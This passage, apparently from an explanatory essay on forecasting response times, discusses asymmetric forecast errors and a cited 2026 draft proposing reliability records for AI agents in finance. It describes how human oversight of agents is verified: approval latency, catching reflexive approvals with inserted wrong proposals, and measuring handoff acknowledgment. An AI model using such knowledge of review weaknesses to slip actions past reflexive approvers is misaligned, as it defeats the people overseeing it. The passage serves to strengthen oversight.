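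The Brier score doesn't reflect this difference, because it penalises a twenty-point error equally in either direction. It also penalises a forecast of 80% instead of 60%, though that error would not change the decision here. The agent should therefore check whether forecasts near 30% tend to be too high or too low.

When the agent overestimates the chance of an answer, it waits and records the timeout, which tends to correct the estimate. An underestimate can persist if the agent stops checking for replies once it has acted.

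### Response times as evidence about financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft dated September, proposes a standard record for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. Response times would be part of the evidence about the agent's reliability. The record states how independently the agent works, where it may operate, what it may do and which controls contain it. It also has an expiry date and a list of changes that make it invalid, such as a new model that could alter tested behaviour. A response-time forecast could have a similar list, including a new responder, channel or message template.

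In one of the proposal's levels of autonomy, a person approves every material action. To check that this happens, Hsu and colleagues would look at how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes, and would not accept a setting that requires approval as proof. If the log shows people accepting everything by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous level, whatever its settings. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, to see how many the reviewers catch.

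At the next level, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. The evidence at this level includes how long a person takes to acknowledge the handoff, how long that person takes to be competently in control, and what the agent does during the delay.

An average over acknowledged handoffs would leave out the ones nobody picked up, which are the failures the test is meant to find. The institution should instead report Kaplan–Meier estimates of the share acknowledged within fixed times.

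Approval latency also has a different meaning here than in a waiting forecast. A one-second approval lets an agent continue quickly, but many of them in a log suggest that nobody is reading the requests. An institution that judged its reviewers only by speed would reward the reflexive approvals that Hsu and colleagues want to detect.
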